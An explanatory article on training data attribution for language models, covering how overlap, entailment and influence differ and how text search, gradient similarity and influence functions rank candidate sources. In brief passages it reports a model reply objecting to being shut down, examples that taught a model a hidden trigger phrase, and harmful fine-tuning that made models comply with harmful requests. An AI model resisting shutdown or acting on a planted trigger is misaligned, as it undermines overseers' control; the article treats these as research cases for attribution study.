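# Telling genuine support from surface overlap when a model's behaviour is explained by its training data

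## What does it mean for training examples to support a model's behaviour?

Research on training data attribution traces what a model does back to its training data. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines attribution as measuring the influence of each training entity on a model behaviour. The entity may be a single token, a document or an entire dataset, and the behaviour may be anything measurable, such as one prediction or the average error on a test. Researchers studying language models often produce a candidate set, which is a small group of training examples, picked from millions or billions, that they propose as the explanation for a model's answer, its accuracy on a task or its preference between two sentences. Whether a candidate set is a good explanation depends on what "support" means, and researchers use the word in several senses.

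### Pretraining, loss and gradients

Developers pretrain a language model by training it to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of writing, the pretraining corpus. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the penalty for its prediction, called the loss, is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. In *ORCA*, an early attempt to find the pretraining examples behind a model's skill at a task, Han and Tsvetkov (2022) write pretraining as θ = argmin L(D; θ), a search for the parameters θ (the model's adjustable numbers) that give the lowest loss L over the corpus D.

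The training corpora are very large. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) worked with an 8-billion-parameter model and 365 million training passages. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data. One of the models it covers, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, learned from about 3.2 billion documents.

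To lower the loss, training relies on the gradient. For a given document this is a list with one number per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(d)

Here ∇L(d) is the gradient of the loss on document d, and η is the step size. The same step also changes the model's loss on every other text. The loss on a question q and its answer changes by approximately −η ∇L(q)·∇L(d). If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on d makes the answer more probable, while opposite directions make it less probable. Han and Tsvetkov choose pretraining examples on this principle. Influence functions, which are formulas for estimating an example's effect without retraining, refine it by correcting for the curvature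 of the loss.

How far a document moves the parameters also depends on what the model has already learned. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the gradient of the loss on a token contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. A sentence that the model already predicts with near certainty therefore hardly moves the parameters, however relevant it may look to a reader.

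### Four claims that pass under one name

A researcher who presents a candidate set as support for a behaviour may be making any of four claims. The first is that the examples overlap with the behaviour in words, topic, format or length. The second is that they entail the answer, so that a reader could get it from them alone. The third is influence, which means that training on the examples changed the behaviour. The fourth is that training changed the behaviour through a mechanism the researcher can name, by building a particular computation inside the model. Each claim takes more work to establish than the one before. A researcher can check the first two by reading the texts, but the third requires evidence about the effect of training, and the fourth also requires examining the inside of the model.

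Entailment and influence are the two kinds of support that differ most. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call them corroborative and contributive attribution. A corroborating source contains the same words as the output, a paraphrase of it, or something from which it follows. Judging whether a source contributed requires comparing the model with another model trained without that source. Worledge and colleagues also observe that a corroborating set does not depend on the model. If a different model, trained on different data, produced the same sentence, the same sources would corroborate it equally well. Overlap and entailment are therefore relations between two texts, and neither establishes how a particular model arrived at its answer.

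Yu and colleagues provide a clear example of overlap without entailment. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, and then asked it for the function's output. In some versions of the training data, they also included as many lexical distractors as fact documents. A distractor copies the question's format exactly but describes another function, so the question can't be answered from it. Overlap can also lie almost entirely outside the behaviour being explained. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that when *OLMoTrace* was used on a model's moral judgments, 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's written-out reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision, so the matches offer very little to explain the decision.

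A document can entail a model's answer without having influenced it. Worledge and colleagues use the diameter of the moon as their running example. A web page that gives it as 3,475 kilometres entails the answer, but if the page went online after training ended, it had no influence on the model. A page in the training corpus can also have almost no influence. If thousands of pages give the figure, a model trained without one of them would very probably answer the same way. Chang and colleagues suspect a similar effect for very common facts, which a model may learn so early that the relevant gradients have faded by the end of training. When they looked for the passages that most influenced their model's correct answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top result was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Deleting every page that gives the moon's diameter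 might well remove the answer even if deleting one page would not, so a claim about influence has to specify which set of examples it concerns.

A successful experiment usually shows that training examples influence a model's behaviour, but not how. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied grammatical preferences, such as a model's preference for "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" over the same sentence with "herself". For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they picked out 60,000 influential training sentences that their filters did not flag as containing the phenomenon itself, and trained new models without them. Accuracy on held-out sentence pairs fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than it did after the removal of random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The influential sentences therefore mattered, but the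 drop in accuracy fits more than one account of how the model works. The model might track the structure of the clause, or it might add up several simpler cues that usually point to the right pronoun.

A claim about mechanism would need further evidence that a component of the model carries the preference and that training on those sentences formed that component. Matching text cannot provide this evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, makes this point about *OLMoTrace* and similar tools. These tools can find spans in a translation, a poem or a chain of reasoning that also occur in the training data, but the spans do not explain how the model combined its sources.

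The example from Dai and colleagues also shows that a candidate set can have influence without entailment. No sentence in their sets entails that "themselves" is correct, yet removing the sets damages the model's preference for it. The reverse is also possible, so neither claim implies the other.

Whether a source influenced a model's behaviour depends on what counts as a change in that behaviour. Worledge and colleagues distinguish a change in the loss from a change in what the output means. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometres", but would have said "at least 3,000 kilometres" without a certain source. The source contributed on the second measure, because the original figure does not follow from the new answer. If the model would instead have said "3,475,000 metres", the source would not have contributed on that measure, because the meaning is the same. The loss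 on the original wording might have changed in both cases.

Support also depends on how the examples' effect is tested. One can leave the examples out and retrain, or train the finished model on them again. Han and Tsvetkov chose the second method because retraining was too expensive, and they scored a candidate set by the model's performance after the extra training minus its performance before. They concede that this could miss a text the model had already learned too thoroughly earlier. The two methods are related but can give different results.

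### Two meanings of "spurious"

Support is spurious when a candidate set of training examples would match a behaviour even if the examples had no influence on it. This is an error in the explanation, and the model itself may be working well.

Machine learning researchers more often use "spurious" in the phrase "spurious correlation", where it has a different meaning. A spurious correlation is a surface regularity that holds often enough in the data to be useful but is not what the task is about. A model that relies on one has learned a shortcut. In that case the error is in the model, and the examples that taught the shortcut are real causes of its behaviour.

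A possible instance comes from Chang and colleagues. Their model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" to complete a sentence about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died. The passage their method ranked most influential was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California who writes about Ethiopia. The second was a comment on a song whose title contains both "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu". Neither has anything to do with Shumye. Chang and colleagues cautiously suggest that a model with no knowledge of a person may fall back on statistical associations, such as those between names and nationalities. If that is right, the passages did contribute to the answer, but by teaching the model to guess from a name. However, the ranking only estimates influence, and for a question about the city where Cadillac was formed, the same method ranked a podcast announcement first.

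The two meanings are independent of each other, as a grid makes plain. The cases in the bottom row are hypothetical.

| | The examples illustrate a general rule | The examples illustrate a surface regularity |
|---|---|---|
| **Training on them changed the behaviour** | Documents by Yu and colleagues that teach an invented rule for sorting objects into queues, which the model must then apply to new objects | Passages that link the name Alemayehu with Ethiopia, if the model guesses the place of death from the name |
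| **Training on them changed nothing** | One more statement of the sorting rule, after the model has mastered it | The same Alemayehu passages, if the model had already learned from a biography of Shumye where he died |

Everything in the bottom row is spurious support, including the case on the left, where the examples illustrate exactly the right rule. The shortcut is at the top right, and its examples pass any test of influence. If the guess about Addis Ababa depends on the name, then removing the Alemayehu passages and retraining would make that answer less probable, just as removing the sorting documents would make the sorting worse. A causal test can therefore separate the rows but not the columns. Separating the columns requires cases in which the rule and the shortcut lead to different answers, such as a man called Alemayehu who died in Rome. Yu and colleagues partly guard against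 shortcuts in their sorting task by testing the model on new objects, with different combinations of attributes, in wording unlike that of the training documents.

### Why a match is weak evidence

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model gave an answer, searches the training corpus and finds 20 passages that match the answer very well. Suppose also that one in a million irrelevant documents happens to match it in wording or topic (the figure is invented). A corpus of a billion documents would then contain about 1,000 such documents, and a corpus the size of OLMo's would contain more than 3,000. The researcher should expect to find 20 good matches whether or not any of them influenced the answer.

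A likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. It is the chance of the find if the examples mattered, divided by the chance of the same find if they did not:

LR = P(at least 20 good matches, if the examples mattered) / P(at least 20 good matches, if they did not)

By Bayes' rule, the researcher should multiply the prior odds that the examples mattered by this ratio. With 1,000 look-alikes expected, both probabilities are practically 1, and so is the ratio. The odds therefore stay the same, and the researcher has learned nothing about influence from the search.

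Suppose a stricter search yields only 10 look-alikes on average, and real support would add about 15 genuine matches. If matches turn up independently of one another (a Poisson distribution), the chance of finding at least 20 is about 0.87 with real support and about 0.0035 without it. The ratio is roughly 250, which is strong evidence. Both searches find the same number of passages, but they differ in how many look-alikes there were to begin with. A researcher cannot learn that by studying the matches alone and needs a comparison, for instance with a matched control, a set that resembles the candidates on the surface but lacks the property under test. The assumption of independence is also generous, because text is copied between web pages and look-alikes tend to come in clusters.

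Even if some documents in the corpus influenced the answer, the researcher may not have found them. Suppose 20 influential documents are among the 1,000 look-alikes. If the search ranks them no higher than the rest, a candidate set of 20 will contain, on average, 0.4 influential documents.

Search tools add to the problem because they are built to return something. *OLMoTrace* keeps a number of matching spans equal to 5% of the response's length in tokens, preferring long spans with uncommon words. An average response of 458 tokens gets 23 spans, if there are enough matches. Liu, Blanton and colleagues use the heuristic that training examples with the same wording as a response are likely to be influential, which is a reasonable way to decide where to look. But they warn users not to read the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as supporting evidence for it.

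Documents that only look similar can also outrank the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes an experiment on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. In longer snippets, the new names broke the text into short exact fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

This argument depends on the rate of look-alikes, and one in a million is far too high for some kinds of match. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) measured how often new human writing repeats an existing corpus by chance. They checked every run of consecutive tokens in Reddit posts and scientific texts against the Pile, a corpus of 334 billion tokens collected before those texts appeared. Only 5% of the two-token runs were new to the corpus, but 98% of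 the ten-token runs were, and the longest match in a sample of 500 documents was 66 tokens. A model that reproduces 100 tokens of a training document word for word is therefore very unlikely to have done so by coincidence, so the likelihood ratio is large in such a case.

Rare names work in a similar way. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, BM25, a standard search score that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, consistently did well at finding the true sources. The invented function names appeared almost nowhere except in the documents that defined them, so a document with the right name was nearly always the right document. The distractors used the same format with different names. Few questions about a real corpus contain such a distinctive term, but some do, such as the name of an obscure village, a serial number, or a misspelling found on only one website.

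Even a long match doesn't guarantee that a particular training example supports the model's output. Merrill and colleagues found a model producing a 64-token stretch of a standard software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. The match is good evidence that the model learned the licence from its training data, but no evidence of which copies it learned from.

The same difficulty arises with less obvious copies. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from their first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of the passages. They then searched the original training data for close variants of these passages. Because the search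 took a lot of computation, they checked only a few, chosen at random, and in every case found near-duplicates whose small differences had let them escape deletion. When they instead deleted anything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the model could still complete about 1% of the passages, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A long match is therefore good evidence that the model learned the wording from some copy or near-copy, but much weaker evidence that it learned it from the particular document the search returned.

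## How are candidate examples found, and what misleads each search?

A pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read in full, so researchers score its documents by computer and take the highest-scoring ones as candidates. Some scores depend only on the text, while others use the model's gradients, either directly or through an influence function. All of them are substitutes for measuring influence itself, which would require retraining the model without the documents in question. Each substitute favours a particular kind of document that looks influential but isn't.

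### Searching the text

The strictest text search accepts only exact matches. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that begins there, so passages that begin alike are next to each other, as in a dictionary. To find the longest match starting at a given point in a response, the tool finds where the text from that point would fall in the list and compares it with the two neighbouring entries, since no other passage can match more of it. Each starting point needs only one lookup, so searching 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

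The tool then discards any match that lies inside a longer one, runs past the end of a sentence or begins in the middle of a word. It ranks the rest by the product of their tokens' overall frequencies, which puts long spans and rare words first. For each span it keeps, it retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if more than ten contain the span. A user who looks up a phrase from a common software licence therefore sees ten randomly chosen copies.

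According to Liu and colleagues, a match shows where a model may have learned a sequence of words. In one of their examples, a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool displayed web pages with the same words, which a user could open to check the claim. In another, a phrase from a Tolkien-style story turned up in fan fiction about hobbits. The tool's makers warn against treating a match as a cause of the output, and neither example shows that the model would have written anything different without those pages. Their evaluation measured only relevance, which a language model rated on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 1.82 for the top document and 1.50 for the top five.

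Exact matching can also miss the true source, as it did in the experiment on code with renamed variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* measured this effect with mean reciprocal rank, which divides one by the position of the first correct result and averages that over all queries. A search that always ranks the source first scores 1, and one that always ranks it tenth scores 0.1. OLMoTrace scored higher than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, but 30 to 45 percentage points lower on snippets longer than 15 tokens.

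BM25 is more tolerant, because it counts shared words regardless of their order. In its usual form, the score of a document d for a query q is a sum over the words t of the query:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b·ℓ))

Here f is the number of times t occurs in d, ℓ is the length of d divided by the average length, and k and b are constants. The weight of a word is IDF(t) = log(1 + (C − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where C is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain t. In a corpus of a million documents, a word found in ten has a weight of about 11.5, and a word found in half has a weight of about 0.7. The fraction containing f limits the effect of repetition. If k is 1.5 and the document is of average length, ten mentions count only 2.2 times as much as one. Longer documents also need more mentions to reach the same score.

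BM25 scores passages by the words they share with a claim, so it can rank a passage highly even if the passage doesn't support the claim. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after a factual correction, where one passage supports a claim and the other refutes it. The two can share nearly all their words. For a claim about the monthly reach of a company's network, BM25 ranked a correct passage first, a contradictory one second and an unrelated one third. At the best cut-off, its precision was 0.59, so about four in ten of the passages it returned did not support the claim. BM25 can also miss a source that states the fact in different words, because such a source loses most of its score.

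Embedding similarity works better when the wording differs. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and the search ranks documents by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and the query's. The network may be the model under study or a separate one. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) averaged the output of a layer inside the model over the tokens. But texts on the same subject tend to have similar vectors whether or not they agree. On the Wikipedia pairs, the embedding search that Chen and colleagues tried had a precision of 0.54, slightly lower than BM25's.

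A text search can also bias an influence search when it is used to select the candidates. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) saved computation in some experiments by calculating influence only for the 10,000 sequences with the highest scores on a simplified BM25. They warn that this filter hides some of the most interesting cases, in which a model generalises from a text that shares few words with the query. If two queries lead to different influential texts, the difference may also come from the filter.

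### Comparing gradients

Gradient similarity replaces resemblance between texts with a prediction about training. A training step of size η on a document d changes the loss on the query q by about −η times the dot product of their gradients, g(q) and g(d), and that product depends on the angle φ between them:

ΔL(q) ≈ −η g(q)·g(d) = −η |g(q)| |g(d)| cos φ

The bars stand for the lengths of the gradients. Since η and both lengths are positive, a positive cosine predicts a lower loss on the query. The estimate assumes the loss has a constant slope, but the slope changes as the parameters move, and the resulting error grows with the square of the step size. The prediction is therefore least reliable for large steps and for cosines close to zero.

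A gradient at the end of training only describes the effect of one more training step. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which adds up estimates of these one-step effects over the course of training. Ideally it would use the parameters from each time the model trained on example d, but in practice it uses a few saved checkpoints.

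Ranking by dot product can favour long documents, because the gradient of a passage is the sum of the gradients of its tokens. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the query's gradient is (1, 0). A short, relevant document has the gradient (0.8, 0.6), and a long, rambling one has (2, 20). The dot products are 0.8 and 2, so the long document ranks first, although its gradient is almost at right angles to the query's. Ranking by cosine reverses the order, because the cosines are 0.8 and about 0.1. Unusual documents can also rank too high. *RelatIF* (2020) reports that the examples with the highest influence scores tend to be atypical or misclassified, and otherwise unrelated to the test case.

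Using the cosine changes the question slightly. With a fixed step size, the long document really would lower the loss more, but it would also greatly change everything else the model does. The cosine compares documents by how much they lower the loss for a given amount of parameter change, which is closer to what people mean when they ask for texts that explain one particular answer.

The cosine doesn't remove every effect of length. Chang and colleagues asked their model which language the word "Présent" is in, and it wrongly answered English. One of the highest-ranked passages was a website notice, repeated many times, that an entry was available only in English or certain other languages. Each repetition adds to the gradient in much the same direction, so the total points in a misleading direction. Chang and colleagues suspect that such accumulation explains many of their irrelevant results,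 although they add that the passage may also have made "English" a more likely answer in general.

A shared format can also produce false matches. Chang and colleagues wrote their queries as sentences to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". Part of such a query's gradient reflects its wording, and a training document with the same template has a similar component whatever fact it contains. Using differently worded documents avoids this problem, but Chen and colleagues considered gradients comparable only when the query and the training text have the same question-and-answer construction, so they left TracIn out of their test on Wikipedia pairs.

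The hardest artefact to correct comes from facts that the model has already learned well. Because the gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, a sentence whose key word has a probability of 0.99 gives a fiftieth of the signal it would give at 0.5, other things being equal. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation. In their first benchmark, they fine-tuned a model on sentences about real facts and then searched for those sentences. Saturation affected the results because the model may have learned some of the facts beforehand. They therefore built a second benchmark around invented entities, such as "entity-3300", that could not have appeared in the model's earlier training. Gradient methods were much more competitive with BM25 on the invented facts, although these also came in several wordings, which put BM25 at a disadvantage.

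Dividing by the length of the gradient would restore a weak signal if the document contained only the sentence stating the fact. In a longer passage, the less predictable sentences determine the gradient's direction, and the sentence stating the fact hardly contributes. Measuring the log-odds of the answer instead of the loss would cancel the factor of 1 − p. Using checkpoints from before the model learned the fact might also help, but TracIn performed even worse when Chen and colleagues tried earlier checkpoints of a fine-tuned model.

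### Influence functions

The dot product predicts the result of one training step. An influence function estimates where training would have ended up if one document had been given slightly more weight.

Let J be the average loss over all N training documents, and suppose that training has found the parameters θ* that minimise it. Now give document d a small extra weight ε, so that the new optimum minimises J(θ) + εL(d; θ). The gradient is zero at a minimum, and therefore

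∇J(θ* + Δθ) + ε∇L(d) ≈ 0

where Δθ is the shift from the old optimum to the new one. At θ* itself the gradient of J was zero. After a small shift it is about HΔθ, where the Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of J, which describe how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves. Substituting this and solving for the shift gives

Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(d)

The loss on the query changes by its own gradient times this shift:

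ΔL(q) ≈ −ε ∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(d)

Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of d, and setting it to −1/N amounts to removing the existing one. The influence score is the product of the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training gradient. A positive score means that more weight on d would make the answer more probable.

The inverse Hessian discounts movement in directions where the loss curves steeply. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 100 and 1, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). One document has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Their dot products with the query are equal, but their influence scores are 0.01 and 1. Moving the first parameter would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the corpus, so training would move it only slightly. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the correction as favouring influence on one concept over changes that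 disturb the model broadly. If the Hessian is a multiple of the identity matrix, the influence score is proportional to the dot product, so the correction doesn't change the ranking.

### Approximations for large models

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 64 quintillion entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. An older algorithm, LiSSA, avoids doing either by approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient in small steps, but it often needs thousands of steps and must start over for every query.

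Grosse and colleagues used a faster approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own smaller matrix. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of the signals entering the layer and the error signals coming back from its outputs. EK-FAC treats these two sets of signals as independent and summarises each in its own table. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the full matrix would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries, while the two tables together have 285 million. Assuming independence distorts the estimated strength of the curvature, so EK-FAC measures it again from actual gradients, along the directions given by the tables. Grosse and colleagues can then multiply the query gradient by the approximate inverse once and compare the result with each training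 gradient.

Grosse and colleagues used this method to study models of up to 52 billion parameters, though they considered only the weights of one type of layer, the multilayer perceptrons, and searched only a sample of the pretraining data. For a reply in which an assistant objected to being shut down, the top passages for a model with 810 million parameters again shared vocabulary with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but little else. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, does not want its human colleagues to leave. Grosse and colleagues conclude that larger models generalise more abstractly. If they are right, the passage about bishops may be real support for the smaller model's behaviour, since that model learned more from words than from themes.

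They were less sure about passages whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens. These often looked irrelevant, so they excluded the most extreme cases from their main examples, though they could not tell whether the influence was genuine or an algorithmic error. Influence was also spread across many sequences, with the top 1% accounting for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In the eight queries whose distributions they plotted, no single sequence would have raised the log-probability of the whole answer by more than 1. A short list of top results may therefore be correct and still leave out most of what produced the answer.

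Shortening the gradients also saves computation. Random projection multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers, reducing billions of entries to tens of thousands. The dot product of two shortened gradients is close to that of the originals on average, but some noise remains. Chang and colleagues reduced every gradient to 65,536 numbers. This let them store the results for all 365 million passages in their corpus, C4, in 87 terabytes and reuse them for every new query. The scores for their largest model were still improving at that size, so the compression probably lost some useful information.

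### What the score estimates in an unfinished network

The derivation above assumes that training has reached a single, well-defined minimum. Developers of language models usually stop training earlier, and a large network has many sets of parameters that fit the data equally well. The Hessian H may then have no inverse or have negative curvature in some directions. Researchers therefore replace H with G + λI. The Gauss–Newton matrix G approximates the Hessian but never has negative curvature, and the damping term λI adds a little curvature in every direction so that an inverse exists.

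Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated what the score means after these changes. They compared influence estimates with the results of retraining networks with one example removed, and divided the discrepancy into five parts. Three arise because the two procedures measure different things. Retraining starts from scratch, while the influence estimate starts from the finished network. Damping keeps the new parameters near the old ones, which ordinary retraining does not. And if the original training stopped early, further training would change the network even with no example removed. The other two parts are approximation errors, one from treating curved responses as straight and one from inverting the matrix imperfectly. In all their experiments with neural networks, the first three parts contributed more to the discrepancy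 than these errors did.

They named the quantity that the score does approximate the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For a document d with extra weight ε, it is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/N) Σ D(θ, θₛ; i) + εL(d; θ) + (λ/2)|θ − θₛ|²

where θₛ stands for the parameters at the end of training, whether or not they had converged. The quantity D measures how far the network's output on training example i has moved from its output at θₛ. The formula describes a finished model that gives d slightly more weight while it keeps its other predictions, and its parameters, much as they were.

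The difference is large. Bae and colleagues removed random examples one at a time from a set of handwritten digits and measured the change in test loss. For a simple network, the influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch and 0.22 with retraining from the finished parameters, but 0.98 with the PBRF. For a deeper network, ResNet-20, the figures were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. A high influence score is therefore closer to predicting what would happen if the finished model were trained a little more than what would have happened if the example had never been in the corpus. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is sufficient for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled data. Grosse and colleagues are more cautious. They expect it to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, and they checked their estimates only against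 the PBRF.

The linear approximation estimates the influence of a set of candidates by adding up its members' scores, so it misses cases where two documents are interchangeable or work only in combination. The error from this approximation rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the training data. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) therefore defines the PBRF for a group of examples and evaluates its estimates against the full, non-linear response.

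### How TrackStar corrects the scores

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, applies several corrections to the gradients before comparing them. For any text z, a query or a training passage, it computes

G(z) = R^(−1/2) · P · ∇L(z)/√V

and the score is the cosine between G(q) and G(d). V holds the average squared gradient of each parameter, and dividing by its root prevents a few parameters with habitually large gradients from dominating. P is the random projection. R records which components of the shortened gradients tend to be large together, so it serves as an approximation to the Hessian. Taking the cosine removes the advantage of long documents.

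When Chang and colleagues computed R only from training passages, many results merely copied the form of the question. They therefore mixed in a second matrix computed from the queries. Because all the queries share a template, the template's components are large in this second matrix, and TrackStar gives them less weight. The remaining components are more specific to the individual fact.

They tested the corrections on about 5,400 factual queries against all of C4. An automatic classifier decided whether each retrieved passage entailed the fact. It was wrong in slightly more than one in ten of the cases they checked by hand.

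| Score | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with an entailing text in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% |
| With unit normalisation (cosine) | 0.252 | 39.3% |
| With the mixed matrix R as well (TrackStar) | 0.338 | 51.5% |

The dot product in the first row already includes the division by √V, so nearly all of the improvement from 0.003 to 0.252 comes from removing the effect of gradient length. The table's scores are for entailment, on which BM25 still did better, at 0.687. But the top passages after normalisation also had more effect on the model. One extra training step on them raised the probability of the right answer about 50 times as much as a step on the dot product's top passages.

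Chang and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the effect rose. Normalisation lowers the rank of passages that change the model a lot in general, and some of those might be expected to strongly affect the answer too. They infer from the rise that much of the dot product's ranking was noise.

A smaller experiment separates the effects of the other corrections. On 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, normalisation alone raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.266. Adding √V raised it to 0.300, and then adding an ordinary R made no real difference, at 0.295. Replacing the ordinary R with the mixed R raised it to 0.365, which suggests that the gain came from discounting the template. The number of look-alikes also mattered in this experiment. TRAK, an earlier gradient method without normalisation, scored 0.401 when each query came with only 300 distractors, but 0.001 when it searched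 all 19.6 million sentences.

None of these corrections restores the signal from a fact the model learned early. TrackStar uses gradients from the final checkpoint, and for the most common facts in C4, the share of its top results that were passages that entailed the fact fell. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to saturation and partly to faulty questions in their data.

### Do influence functions work on language models?

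Li, Zhao and colleagues tested influence functions directly in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Findings of EMNLP, 2025) and report that the functions performed poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters. They then computed influence with LiSSA, a newer approximation called DataInf, and a plain gradient product that leaves out the Hessian. For comparison, they also ranked examples by the similarity of the model's internal representations.

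In one task, Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful instructions and answers with harmless ones and looked for the source of the model's later harmful replies. When half of the data was harmful, the influence methods ranked a harmful example first in 82.5% to 95% of cases. When only 8% was harmful, the figure fell to between 0.1% and 21.2%, and for one of the two models it was below the 8% that random choice would achieve. DataInf ranked an example about recycling paper as the most influential for a reply about insider trading. Representation similarity found a harmful example in at least 96% of cases. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they traced sentences to training examples with the same emotion or grammatical task, and when they looked for the examples that had taught a model to respond to a hidden trigger phrase. On simple arithmetic problems, however, the influence methods were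 right at least 94% of the time.

How strongly these results count against influence functions depends on how a correct example was defined. In most of the tasks, an example was correct if it belonged to the same category as the query, which suits a measure of similarity. The harmful-data task is stronger evidence because the harmful examples, as a group, clearly caused the change in behaviour. Models fine-tuned on the harmless examples alone stayed safe, while those fine-tuned on the mixed data complied with about 90% of harmful requests. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected. The examples chosen by representation similarity gave better models on the emotion and grammar tasks, and there was little difference on arithmetic.

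They offer three reasons for the failures. The first is that damping overwhelms the curvature. If the Hessian is close to zero in most directions, the inverse of H + λI is nearly a multiple of the identity, and the score is little more than a dot product. This fits their finding that methods with and without a Hessian gave similar results. But the inverse can still change the ranking if the gradients lie mainly in the few remaining directions. Grosse and colleagues found that correcting for curvature brought the scores closer to the PBRF, including in a language model with 810 million parameters.

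The second reason is that no one can say exactly when fine-tuning has converged, and the accuracy of the influence methods fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint. Finally, Li and colleagues argue that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, yet only the harmful data made the model unsafe. The equal distance is weaker evidence than it seems, because two shifts of the same length can have different directions, and the influence score depends on direction since it multiplies the shift by the gradient of the query.

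The first version of the paper appeared in September 2024, shortly before TrackStar. Li and colleagues do not divide their scores by gradient length, the step that mattered most on C4, and this may explain part of the failure. For about half of their facts, Chang and colleagues found a passage that entailed the fact among the top ten of 365 million passages, a far larger search than one over a few hundred fine-tuning examples. The retraining experiment by Dai and colleagues is also encouraging, because the influential sentences mattered more than random ones.

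Normalisation does not always make gradient methods effective, though. Chen and colleagues tested a version of TracIn with both unit normalisation and a correction like √V on a pool of only 10,000 sentences. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at most 0.02, while BM25 reached 0.40.

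## Can search methods tell a true source from a look-alike?

When a test uses real facts, researchers can disagree about which documents a search should have found, because the model may have learned a fact from any of thousands of pages, including some it saw long before the experiment. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the facts, as Akyürek and colleagues did for their second benchmark. If a model knows an invented fact after fine-tuning, it must have learned that fact from the documents the researchers planted. Researchers can also plant look-alikes and check whether a search ranks them below the real sources.

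The guarantee applies to the planted documents as a group. It does not establish how much each one contributed, or whether other documents also affected the answer, for instance by making the model more familiar with the question's format.

### A benchmark of invented functions and rules

Yu and colleagues turned their invented facts into the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), designed to vary one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on two tasks. In the function task, each fact is that a particular function returns the same value for every input. Yu and colleagues added the names of the functions and values to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, so its pretraining couldn't help. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the documents, which are 109 to 170 words long and come in seven styles, such as a tutorial, a test suite and a cheat sheet.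 None of them contains the phrase "the output of" or demonstrates the function on a number from 1 to 100. The questions use both the phrase and a number in that range, as in "The output of f7(67) is", so the model can't answer them by completing a memorised sentence.

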